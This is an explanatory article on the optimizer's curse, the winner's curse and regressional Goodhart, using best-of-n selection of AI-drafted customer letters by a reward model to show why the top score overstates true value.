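# The Optimizer's Curse and the Winner's Curse: What Happens When the Best-Scored of a Few Options Is Chosen

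## Choosing by an imperfect score

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. It arises when someone compares several options by imperfect estimates and picks the one that looks best, even if the estimates aren't too high on average. The winner's curse is a related effect in auctions. For example, the company that wins the drilling rights to a piece of seabed is often the one whose geologists guessed too high. Researchers began writing about the two effects in the 1970s, focusing on oil leases and investment projects. The same reasoning applies to software that has an AI model write several answers and keeps the one with the best score.

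An option can score highest because it is good or because the error in its estimate happened to be favourable, and usually both contribute.

### Four drafts and a scoring model

Suppose a company uses an AI model to answer letters from customers. For each letter, the model writes four drafts, a second model rates each draft from 0 to 10, and the software sends the one with the highest rating. Engineers call this procedure best-of-n, where n is the number of drafts, here four. The second model is a reward model, meaning a model trained to predict how people, or some reference judge, would rate an answer.

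Each draft is a candidate, meaning one of the options being compared. An oil tract or an investment project can also be a candidate. A candidate's true value is what it is worth to whoever is choosing. For a draft, that is how well the letter would settle the customer's problem, on the same scale from 0 to 10. Nobody knows the true value when the letter goes out, so the software ranks the candidates by an estimate of it, called the score or proxy. The score differs from the true value because the people whose ratings went into the reward model disagreed with one another, the number of ratings was limited, and no reader can tell from the text of a letter whether the replacement part has actually shipped.

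A score is unbiased if its errors average zero for each candidate before any selection takes place. If a single draft were scored many times, with a fresh error each time, the scores would average out at the draft's true value. Because a reward model will often give the same text the same score twice, the repeated scores are better imagined as coming from many reward models, each built from a different sample of ratings. An unbiased score can still be inaccurate. It can miss by two points every time, provided the misses above and below cancel. Real reward models may well also have steady biases, such as one toward longer letters, but the curse occurs even without them.

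With invented numbers, one round might look like this:

| Draft | True value (unknown at the time) | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 8.0 | +1.5 |
| B | 7.0 | 6.8 | −0.2 |
| C | 5.0 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| D | 5.5 | 4.3 | −1.2 |

The four errors happen to cancel, so the average score and the average true value are both 6.0. The software sends draft A, whose score exceeds its true value by 1.5 points. This difference between the chosen candidate's score and its true value is called the overstatement. Decision analysts call its average over many such choices the expected disappointment. The optimizer's curse is the positive average overstatement that comes from choosing the highest score. A single round can't establish this, since the top-rated draft in the next round could easily be underrated. Showing why the average must be positive, and how large it is, requires a separate proof.

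### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Despite the rating's errors, the company in the table used it to choose a draft worth 6.5, when a random pick would have been worth 6.0 on average. Goodhart's law, which often comes up in discussions of such scores, is therefore too strong in its popular form, which taken literally would rule out choosing drafts by rating at all. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, gives that form as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart put it less bluntly in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, observing that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control.

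Goodhart's law covers several different failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort by mechanism into four forms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal the chooser cares about and a proxy the chooser can observe.

Regressional Goodhart is the form of Goodhart's law in which selecting on a score also selects for the error in it. For example, Draft A ranked first partly because of its 1.5 points of luck.

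Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, a draft with an extremely high rating may be a kind of text for which the reward model's ratings are a poor guide to quality.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy directly, but this doesn't bring about the goal because the two were correlated without the proxy causing the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about AI systems that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

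Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that has its own aims, knows what the proxy is, and exploits it. In the usual example, which may be only a story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The regressional form is the only one that requires just noise and a choice. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy as the goal plus a normally distributed error. A candidate with a large proxy value then probably has both a large goal value and a large error, so the goal will predictably fall short of the proxy. They consider this the simplest of the four effects and the one that no inexact measure can avoid. Demski and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. Their example is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is correlated with ability, so the team gets better players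 than it would by picking at random. But it will be disappointed if it expects the general trend between height and ability to hold as strongly among the players it picked.

The identification seems right in substance. Manheim and Garrabrant's chooser accepts everything above a threshold, whereas the optimizer of decision analysis takes only the top candidate, but the same mechanism operates in both cases. Goodhart's name fits less well, because he was writing about policy, where people react to being measured, and nobody in the four-draft example does. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. "Optimizer's curse" is the older and more exact term for the plain statistical effect.

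Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four forms tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Choosing among four drafts involves very little optimization, so the regressional form is the natural place to begin. The other three could still matter if the company's developers had already trained the writing model to earn high ratings from the same reward model. Each draft would then reflect a great deal of selection before the software compared any of them, and the number of drafts would badly understate how strongly the score had been optimized.

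### From oil tracts to the optimizer's curse

The idea came out of the oil business. In the early 1960s the Atlantic Refining Company bid at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico and won almost everything it bid on, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, a geophysicist in its research department, later told the story to AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine. Management asked the researchers for a remedy. By the next sale everyone in the company knew that the bids had to come down, and each department made its own cuts separately. The geologists lowered their estimated chance of success, the geophysicists shrank the targets, and Bill Campbell, the researcher on the case, had already taken off about 30 percent. The combined bids were so low that the company bought nothing. It had learned that its estimates were too high for the tracts it won, but it did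 not know by how much.

Campbell and a colleague, Bob Clapp, then built a computer simulation of the bidding process and ran 20,000 trials. Capen took over Campbell's part in 1965. The company's lawyers and some of its managers were reluctant to publish, but the research staff saw an advantage in telling everybody, because the whole industry would be better off if all the bidders lowered their bids. In 1970, Capen presented the work to about 600 people and had them guess his weight to show how estimates of a single quantity vary. Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their paper in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* in 1971, and according to AAPG Explorer, the phrase "winner's curse" first appeared there.

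Their central claim, which already resembles the later theory, is that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates may therefore be right on average for all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 article in the journal *Operations Research*, restates this claim and supports it with a formal model.

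The economist Richard Thaler brought the winner's curse to a wider readership and noticed that the term had two meanings. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) considers a common-value auction, in which the item is worth the same to every bidder but the bidders estimate its value differently. In the strong sense of the curse, the winner pays more than the item is worth and so loses money. In the milder sense, which corresponds to overstatement, the item is worth less than the winner's expert estimated, so the winner is disappointed but may still make a profit.

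Choosing the highest estimate can lead to disappointment even without rival bidders. In a two-page note in the *Journal of Finance* in 1974, Keith Brown considered a single firm that evaluates many investment projects and adopts a few. As Thaler summarises the argument, the adopted projects will tend to earn less than the firm projected, even if its projections were unbiased for the full set. In an oil auction, many companies estimate the value of one tract and the highest estimate tends to win it, whereas in Brown's firm one set of analysts estimates many projects and those with the highest estimates get funded. The company with the four drafts, like Brown's firm, chooses among several options and has no rival bidders.

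Ten years later J. R. Harrison and James March extended the point from investment to decisions in general. They used the term "postdecision surprise" for decision makers' regular experience of outcomes worse than they had expected, and showed that it will occur wherever there is great uncertainty or there are many alternatives. Thaler applies this to a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more people the department interviews, the better the person it will hire, but the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations.

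Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect its present name in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which they wrote for decision analysts, who calculate expected values for an organisation's options and rank them. They showed that anyone who takes such estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even when the estimates are unbiased, because the selection itself causes it. They thought their profession had not properly understood this. They also suspected that the effect did the profession some harm, because managers who see one recommended project after another fall short of its projected value may stop trusting the analysis. They cite the three earlier papers, on oil bids, capital projects and postdecision surprise.

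*The optimizer's curse*, a July 2026 post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, recalls that its author, working with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, reached the same idea independently of Smith and Winkler in a 2007 paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". The paper dealt with decision trees, in which a person will face one of several situations and must choose between two actions in each. Choosing the action with the higher estimate in every situation and then averaging those estimates gives too high a value for the tree as a whole. By the author's count, other researchers have cited the paper three times.

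### Is the score too high, and is the choice bad?

According to the Columbia post, the curse is that the naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will bring is too optimistic, "not that the optimizer is making bad decisions." The word "curse" suggests that the person choosing has done something wrong, but whether the winner's score is too high is a separate question from whether the winner is a bad choice.

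Draft A's score is 1.5 points too high. Whether A is a bad choice depends on the comparison, since it is half a point worse than B, the best draft available, and half a point better than the average draft. The size of the overstatement does not determine whether the best draft is chosen. If B had been worth 6.0, with its rating unchanged at 6.8, A would have been the best of the four, and its score would still have been 1.5 points too high. If the reward model had instead rated A at exactly 6.5, its true worth, and B at 6.0, the software would have sent A with no overstatement and passed over the better draft. A reward model that added two points to every draft would inflate all the scores without changing which draft is sent.

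For repeated choices, Smith and Winkler (2007) list the expected disappointment and the probability of a correct choice in separate columns in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*. Work on Goodhart's law has a similar division. Majka and colleagues describe attempts to state formally when optimising a proxy still serves the intended goal and when it damages that goal. These attempts address the choice itself but leave open how far the proxy overstates an option's value.

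Which of the two questions matters more depends on what the chooser uses the score for besides choosing. An oil company bases its bid on its estimate, so an overestimate can directly lose it money. A company that only needs to know which of four drafts to send can tolerate an inflated score of 8.0. But if it sends any draft rated 7 or higher without human review, the inflation causes a mistake, because draft A is sent even though it is worth only 6.5.

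## Why the highest of several unbiased scores is too high

The winning score is too high on average even though each candidate's errors average zero, because that average covers all of the candidate's possible scores, including those too low to win. The software acts on draft A's rating only when A comes first, which happens more often when the rating's error is favourable. When A's rating is unluckily low, the software usually sends another draft, whose own error probably helped it to win.

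Smith and Winkler call a score "conditionally unbiased" if it is correct on average given the true values of all the options. They define a true value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. An actual estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study, while calculating the true value could cost millions.

### The proof

The proof takes only a few lines. This version follows Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, written for engineering students at the Technion in Israel. Write S for a score and T for a true value. "Chosen" is the candidate with the highest score, and "best" is the candidate with the highest true value. They may be the same candidate. In every round of choosing,

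S(chosen) − T(chosen) ≥ S(chosen) − T(best) ≥ S(best) − T(best).

The overstatement, S(chosen) − T(chosen), is at least as large as the error in the best candidate's score, S(best) − T(best). This is because the chosen candidate has the highest score, so S(chosen) is at least S(best), and the best candidate has the highest true value, so T(chosen) is at most T(best).

If the rounds are repeated with the same true values and fresh errors, the candidate with the highest true value is the same in every round, whatever the scores are. Because it isn't picked by its score, and its score is unbiased, its error averages zero. The chosen candidate's overstatement is at least as large as that error in every round, so the average overstatement is zero or more.

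In the table of four drafts, A is the chosen candidate and B is the best. The three expressions are 8.0 − 6.5 = 1.5, 8.0 − 7.0 = 1.0, and 6.8 − 7.0 = −0.2, which are in descending order, as they must be.

The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes the same argument in terms of surprise, which is true value minus score. The chosen candidate's surprise is at most the best candidate's surprise, which averages zero.

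The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed, independent or equally large. Nor does it require every score to be unbiased, since it averages only the best candidate's error. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) points out that, similarly, the option with the lowest estimated cost tends to cost more than its estimate. The paper relates the effect to overfitting in machine learning, where a model performs better on the data used to build it than on new data.

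According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, the average overstatement is exactly zero only if the truly best option is certain to be chosen. This condition needs some care when options are equally good. If two drafts are worth exactly the same and their errors are independent, the software can't make a wrong choice, but the winning score is still too high on average. Leaving aside exact ties in the scores, the overstatement averages zero only when the same best candidate is chosen every time. With normally distributed errors, this is never quite certain, however far ahead the best candidate is, because the errors have no upper limit.

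The middle expression in the proof is useful for keeping the quality of the choice apart from the accuracy of the score. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study experiments in which a firm tries several treatments and adopts the one with the best result. They split the overstatement into two parts:

S(chosen) − T(chosen) = [S(chosen) − T(best)] + [T(best) − T(chosen)].

The last bracket is the regret, the true value the chooser gives up by not picking the best candidate. For the four drafts, the overstatement of 1.5 is 1.0 plus a regret of 0.5. Regret can't be negative. The other bracket can be negative in a single round, but its average can't be. Berman and colleagues derive this from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest score is at least as large as the highest of the average scores.

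It follows that, with unbiased scores, the average overstatement is at least as large as the average regret. If the winners are worth almost as much as their scores on average, the chooser loses little by sometimes picking the wrong option. But a large overstatement doesn't imply any regret, because the winner's score can be far too high even when no other option is better.

### Three options worth nothing

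Smith and Winkler illustrate that extreme case with three options whose true values are all zero. Each score is a separate draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Because every option is worth zero, the winner's overstatement equals the largest of the three draws, which averages 0.85.

This figure can be worked out by hand. Two independent draws from the standard normal distribution differ by 2/√π, or about 1.128, on average. Three draws form three pairs, so their differences add up to 3.385 on average. The two smaller differences always add up to the largest, so the gap between the lowest and highest draws is half the total, or 1.69 on average. The distribution is symmetric around zero, so the highest draw is on average half that gap above zero, at 0.846.

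The winner's score is too high in seven cases out of eight. In the other case, all three scores fall below zero, so even the highest is too low.

The average overstatement is proportional to the size of the errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and three options are equally good, the winner's score is too high by an average of 1.7 points. The options' shared true value doesn't affect the overstatement, because adding the same amount to every option raises the winner's score and its true value equally.

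### How the overstatement grows with the number of candidates

For n equally good candidates, the average overstatement is the average of the largest of the n errors in their scores. Ben-Haim derives this average from the chance that all n scores lie below some level x. If the scores are independent and each lies below x with probability F(x), they all do with probability F(x)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as n grows, so the largest score is less likely to be low.

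No simple general formula gives the resulting average for a normal distribution, but statisticians have long had tables of it. Harter (1961) mentions a 1938 table by Fisher and Yates that covers samples of 2 to 50. The figures below are rounded from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing them.

| Number of equally good candidates | Average overstatement, in standard deviations of the error |
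|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Much of the overstatement is already present with three or four candidates. If a company has its AI model write only four drafts, all worth 6.0, and the ratings have an error of one point, the winning rating will average about 7.0. With the same error, the second candidate adds 0.56 points to the overstatement, the fourth 0.18, the tenth about 0.05 and the thirtieth little more than 0.01. Four candidates therefore produce two-thirds of the overstatement that ten do, and half of what thirty do.

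Real errors may not be normally distributed, but with so few candidates this can't raise the figures much. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives an upper bound of (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations, which holds for independent errors that all follow the same distribution, whatever its shape. The bound is 0.58 for two candidates and 1.13 for four, hardly above the normal figures. For thirty it is 3.8, so with more candidates it matters much more whether very large errors are common.

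The table also assumes that all the scores are equally accurate. For two equally good candidates with normal errors, the average overstatement is 0.40 times the standard deviation of the difference between their errors, even if one score is more accurate than the other. Suppose the company compares a new standard letter with its present one, whose value it knows exactly from years of use. Berman and colleagues call this kind of comparison "champion-challenger". If the two letters are equally good and the new letter's score has an error with a standard deviation of one point, the average overstatement is 0.40 points. The overstatement occurs only when the new letter wins, which happens half the time, and its score is then 0.80 points too high on average.

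### When some candidates really are better

Smith and Winkler described equal true values as "in a sense, the worst possible case", because even perfect estimates would be the same for every option. The overstatement is largest in this case, but the choice does no harm, since all the options are equally good. To study options that differ, they spaced the three true values evenly, with one below zero, one at zero and one above it. They called the distance between neighbours the separation and kept the standard deviation of the errors at 1.

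The 2006 paper gave incorrect figures for the overstatement in this case. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the mistake, and Smith and Winkler published corrected figures in February 2007. The overstatement still falls as the separation grows, but it is considerably larger than first reported and falls more slowly.

| Separation | Overstatement printed in 2006 | Corrected overstatement | Best option chosen |
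|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

(With no separation, the 33% is just the chance that one particular option comes first.)

At a separation of 1.0, the average overstatement is 0.54, about two and a half times the printed figure of 0.22. The 2019 version of Ben-Haim's notes still reproduces the original page with its uncorrected column, twelve years after the correction appeared.

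Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model, without saying what it was. The simulation probably compared the highest score with the true value of the best option instead of the true value of the chosen option. At a separation of 1.0, the highest score averages 1.22. Subtracting the best option's true value, 1.00, gives the printed 0.22. But the best option isn't always chosen, and the chosen option is worth only 0.68 on average, so the correct figure is 0.54. Subtracting the best option's value also reproduces the printed figures at several other separations, apart from small rounding differences.

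If so, the two columns contain the two parts of the overstatement that Berman and colleagues distinguish, and the difference between the columns is the average regret. Regret is zero when the options are equally good, rises to about a third of a standard deviation at separations of 0.6 to 1.0, and falls to about 0.16 at a separation of 2.0. It is largest when the options differ enough for a mistake to matter but not enough for the best one to score highest reliably. The overstatement is largest at zero separation and declines as the separation grows.

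When the separation is 1.0, the best option wins 73% of the time. Its winning scores are still too high on average, because it usually loses when its error is badly unfavourable. A worse option wins the other 27% of the time, and this adds to the overstatement because a worse option usually needs a large favourable error to win.

These figures show why subtracting the number in the table of equally good candidates can be the wrong correction. Subtracting 0.85 from the highest of three scores would be right if the options were all worth the same, but too much at a separation of 1.0. The right amount depends on how widely the true values spread compared with the errors. Reliability measures this, and a Bayesian correction takes it into account.

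### Errors that the candidates share

The errors in all these examples are independent, but real scores often have errors in common. Smith and Winkler mention a company comparing several ways of developing an oil field. If every estimate uses the same figure for the amount of oil in the ground, a mistake in that figure affects them all.

If two options are equally good, each score may still be too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. When the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's score is too high in 75% of cases and too low in 25%. The average overstatement is then half the fixed amount. When the errors are always the same, both scores are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overstatement is zero. When the errors are always opposite, the winner's score is too high every time, and the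 average overstatement is the full fixed amount.

When errors are normal, each candidate's error can be written as a shared part plus a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores equally, so only the candidates' own parts affect which score is highest. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to obtain averages for equally correlated variables from those for independent ones. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average overstatement for equally good candidates is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. With four such candidates, it falls from 1.03 standard deviations when errors are independent to 0.73 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.33 at 0.9.

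The choice also improves when the options share part of their error, if the total amount of error stays the same. In the earlier example of three options at a separation of 1.0, if three-quarters of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of each error is shared, the unshared part has a standard deviation of 0.5. The options are then two of these smaller standard deviations apart. According to the corrected table, the best option now gets the highest score 92% of the time instead of 73%. The average overstatement drops from 0.54 to about 0.1.

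But the shared error is still in the winner's score. Its standard deviation in this example is 0.87, so any single winning score can easily be most of a point too high or too low, even though the average over many rounds is nearly right. Suppose the reward model overrates all four drafts of a letter by a point because each repeats the same false statement about a delivery. The software still picks the same draft, but the extra point may lift a poor letter to 7, the rating at which drafts go out without human review. Any steady bias toward high ratings also stays in the winner's score, on top of what selection adds.

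A shared cause can produce errors of different sizes in different scores. If one plan for the oil field involves many wells and another only a few, overestimating the oil in the ground will probably inflate the larger plan's score by more, and this can change which plan ranks first. Only the part of an error that is the same for every candidate cancels out in the comparison.

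## How much of a winning score is quality and how much is luck

The true values of Smith and Winkler's three options don't change between rounds. When a company answers letters, each letter has four new drafts, so the true values vary as well as the luck. We can then estimate how much of a high score is quality and how much is luck.

### The normal model and reliability

In the simplest model, the score is the true value plus an error, S = T + E. Both are normally distributed, the true values around a mean μ and the errors around zero. The errors are independent of the true values, so a good draft is no more likely than a poor one to get a lucky score.

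Suppose drafts are worth 6.0 on average, and their true values and scoring errors each have a standard deviation of 1 point. Draft A scores 8.0, 2 points above average. Those 2 points are the sum of the draft's real advantage over an average draft and the error in its score. Both come from the same distribution, so on average each contributes 1 point. The best guess at the draft's true value is therefore 7.0.

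The argument also works when the spreads differ. If the errors have three times the variance of the true values, each error is equivalent to the sum of three independent parts, each as variable as the true value. The score's distance from the average then has four interchangeable parts, and the true value supplies a quarter of it. In general,

average of T for a given S = μ + r × (S − μ), where r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

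The fraction r, called the reliability of the score, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true value. It is 1 if the scores have no error and 0 if they are pure noise. In this model it also equals the square of the correlation between score and true value, so a correlation of 0.7 means a reliability of about one half.

Drafts that score 8.0 have an average true value of 7.0, even though the scores are unbiased. Unbiased scores average out to the true value among drafts of equal value, but the chooser needs the average true value among drafts with the same score. A score of 8.0 could come from a draft worth 7 with an error of +1 or from a draft worth 9 with an error of −1. The two errors are equally common, but drafts worth 7 are about 55 times as common as drafts worth 9.

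If the chooser knows μ and r, a draft that scores 8.0 has an expected value of 7.0 whether it was the best of four, the best of sixteen or the only one, because the formula doesn't include the number of drafts. Having more drafts increases the overstatement because it makes a very high winning score more likely.

The formula gives the average true value for a given score, and individual true values vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.71 points. Draft B's score of 6.8 implies an expected value of 6.4, which is 0.6 points below A's, so the chance that A is the better draft is about 73%. In the original table B was better, which under this model would happen in roughly one in four such comparisons.

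A score's reliability depends on the candidates being compared as well as on the scoring method. A reward model may easily tell a good reply to a simple question from a poor reply to a hard one and still be bad at ranking four replies to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.47 between an AI judge's scores and the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, which is the figure that matters for choosing a draft.

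### Four drafts, then sixteen

When true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, because variances add. The highest of four normal draws averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is on average 1.46 points above the mean score. Half of that lead, 0.73 points, is quality, and the rest is luck. If drafts are worth 6.0 on average, the winner scores 7.46 on average and is worth 6.73.

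A perfect scorer would always pick the best draft and gain 1.03 points over a random pick. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-n, proves that no selection rule can gain more than this when true values are normally distributed. The limit is the standard deviation of the true values times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The imperfect scorer gets 71% of that gain. Its average regret, the loss from picking the wrong draft, is 0.30 points, which is less than half of the 0.73-point overstatement.

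In this model, the chooser gets a share of a perfect scorer's gain equal to the correlation between score and true value, however many candidates there are. Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.27, so the model predicts that it would capture 27% of the possible gain when choosing among four answers, and it captured 21%. Its scores took only about twenty distinct values, far from the normal distribution the model assumes, so only a rough match could be expected.

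In the next table, there are still four drafts and their true values still have a standard deviation of 1, and only the size of the errors changes. The last three columns are averages in points.

| Reliability | Standard deviation of the error | Winning score, above the average draft | Real gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
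| 0.5 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.26 | 0.33 | 2.93 |

As the errors grow, the overstatement rises much faster than the real gain falls. At a reliability of 0.1, nine-tenths of the winner's apparent advantage is luck, but the winner is still, on average, a third of a point better than a random draft. That gain may or may not justify writing three extra drafts.

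With sixteen drafts and a reliability of one half, the winning score averages 2.50 points above the average draft, and 1.25 of those points are real. Going from four drafts to sixteen therefore raises both the overstatement and the real gain from 0.73 to 1.25. A manager who tracked only the gap between the scores and how well the letters worked would think the procedure was getting worse, even though the letters had improved by half a point. The regret also grows, from 0.30 to 0.52, because the best of sixteen drafts tends to be better than the best of four, so more is lost by missing it.

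### Why normal errors don't make the top score a bad bet

In the normal model, the expected true value rises by r points for every extra point of score. The winner's score tends to be too high, but the candidate with the highest score still has the highest expected true value. If all the candidates come from the same distribution and their scores are equally reliable, no other way of choosing from those scores does better on average.

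Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a slightly more general version of the formula, which they use to describe regressional Goodhart:

average of T for a given S = μ + r × (S − μ − average error) + a remainder.

Subtracting the average error accounts for a constant bias. The remainder is zero if the errors are normally distributed. The formula also applies to errors with any other distribution that stay within narrow limits, and the remainder becomes negligible as those limits shrink. Gao and colleagues interpret the fraction to mean that selection acts partly on value and partly on noise, in proportion to their variances.

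Gao and colleagues infer that if the regressional form of Goodhart's law were the only one at work, true value would always rise with the score. In their experiments, they used a large reward model as the standard of true value, and found that true value rose at first and then fell as they selected harder. They conclude that either the errors didn't fit the assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law was involved. They mainly suspect the extremal form, in which selection reaches answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

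Their inference doesn't require the true values to be normal. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, each extra point of score multiplies the odds that a draft is worth 7 rather than 6 by about 2.7, whatever those odds were to begin with. The same holds for any two true values, with a larger multiplier when they are further apart, so a higher score always shifts the odds toward the higher value. This requires the error to have the same spread whatever the draft is worth.

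### Unequal noise, and when more candidates do harm

If some scores are noisier than others, the candidate with the highest score may not have the highest expected quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, a score 2 points above average whose error also has a standard deviation of 1 has a reliability of 0.5, so the candidate's expected advantage is 1.0 point. A score 4 points above average whose error has a standard deviation of 3 has a reliability of 0.1, so the expected advantage is only 0.4 points. Someone who knows how noisy each score is can correct the ranking by shrinking the noisier scores further toward the average. Software that just takes the maximum would choose the second candidate, whose expected quality is lower.

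The harm can grow with the number of candidates. Suppose the company's standard letter has a true value of 1, which the company knows exactly, and every new draft has a true value of 0. The drafts' scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The software keeps the standard letter only if every draft scores below 1, and each draft has an 84% chance of doing so. With k drafts, the chance of keeping the standard letter is therefore 0.84^k. This is also the average true value of the choice, because the standard letter is worth 1 and every draft is worth 0.

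| New drafts | Average winning score | Average true value of the choice | The same, if the standard letter's score were equally noisy | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1.55 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 17 | 1.80 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

As the number of drafts increases, the winning score goes up and the value of the choice goes down. Part of the decline would occur even if all the scores were equally noisy, and the fourth column shows how much. This is because all the added drafts are worthless, and adding worthless options to an imperfect comparison can only make the choice worse. In the earlier comparison of four drafts with sixteen, some of the extra drafts were better than any of the first four.

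The difference between the third and fourth columns is the effect of unequal noise. Knowing the standard letter's value exactly improves the choice when there are one or three rivals but worsens it when there are nine, lowering its average value from 0.34 to 0.21. The luckiest of nine worthless drafts usually scores well above 1. If the standard letter's score were noisy, it would sometimes be high enough to beat that draft, but an exact score is never above 1.

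With nine rivals, picking the highest score is still twice as good as picking at random, but with seventeen it becomes slightly worse. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the mathematics of imperfect measures, points out that selecting for a high score is never worse than random on average if error and true value are independent. For any particular set of errors, a candidate wins only if its true value is high enough, and that requirement can't lower the average. The guarantee fails in the example because the only good option is also the only one without any error, so the error depends on the true value. If accuracy were unrelated to quality and all the candidates came from the same distribution, unequal noise would reduce the gain from picking the highest score but couldn't make it worse than picking at random on average.

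Accuracy and quality may well be related in practice. The same post suggests that elaborate plans tend to vary more in their effects and be harder to evaluate, while some very good work, such as a formal mathematical proof, is unusually easy to check. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on best-of-n, includes simulations in which the spread of the error rises with true value and others in which it falls. Across the range of true values in its main simulations, that spread would be about seven times as large at one end as at the other. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the normal model to AI systems that choose among revisions of themselves. It acknowledges that real candidates have unequal noise, which its model leaves out.

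### Heavy-tailed errors and errors related to true value

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. An enormous score then probably comes from an enormous error, and is little help in judging whether the draft is worth 6 or 7. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish weak Goodhart, where selecting harder on the score eventually stops raising true value, from strong Goodhart, where it eventually lowers it. In their examples with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors from an exponential distribution give the weak form, and the average true value of the top scorers levels off. Errors from a power law, which has even more frequent extremes, give the strong form, and the average rises and then falls back to that of an unselected candidate. With normal values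 and errors, the average keeps rising, although score and value become less and less correlated among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign and show that it still holds when error and value are correlated, provided that the true values vary more than the errors. Otherwise a higher score can predict a lower true value. For example, if the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values and a correlation of −0.75 with them, each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point. Such a score is biased, because it systematically overrates poor drafts. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case with unbiased errors of equal variance, in which worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors and ever stricter selection drives the average true value down without limit.

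Most of these results concern selection that gets stricter without limit, but choosing one draft of four keeps the top quarter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb that covers this milder selection. If the errors may be heavy-tailed and the correlation between score and value is 0.9, they advise against keeping less than about the top half. That seems too cautious for a choice among a few drafts. The rule is based on the point where, among the candidates kept, a higher score no longer goes with a higher value. Even past that point, picking the best-scored draft is no worse than picking one at random, as long as the errors are independent of the true values.

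The evidence on whether real scores are heavy-tailed is limited. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the ratings that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The ratings looked roughly normal, except that one model's ratings of random strings of text were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, though they observed only the ratings. They also think that error and value are probably not independent in practice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared reference scores for 8,192 answers to each of four prompts with a normal distribution and found systematic departures, particularly in the tails, though a sample of only four answers would seldom include scores that extreme.

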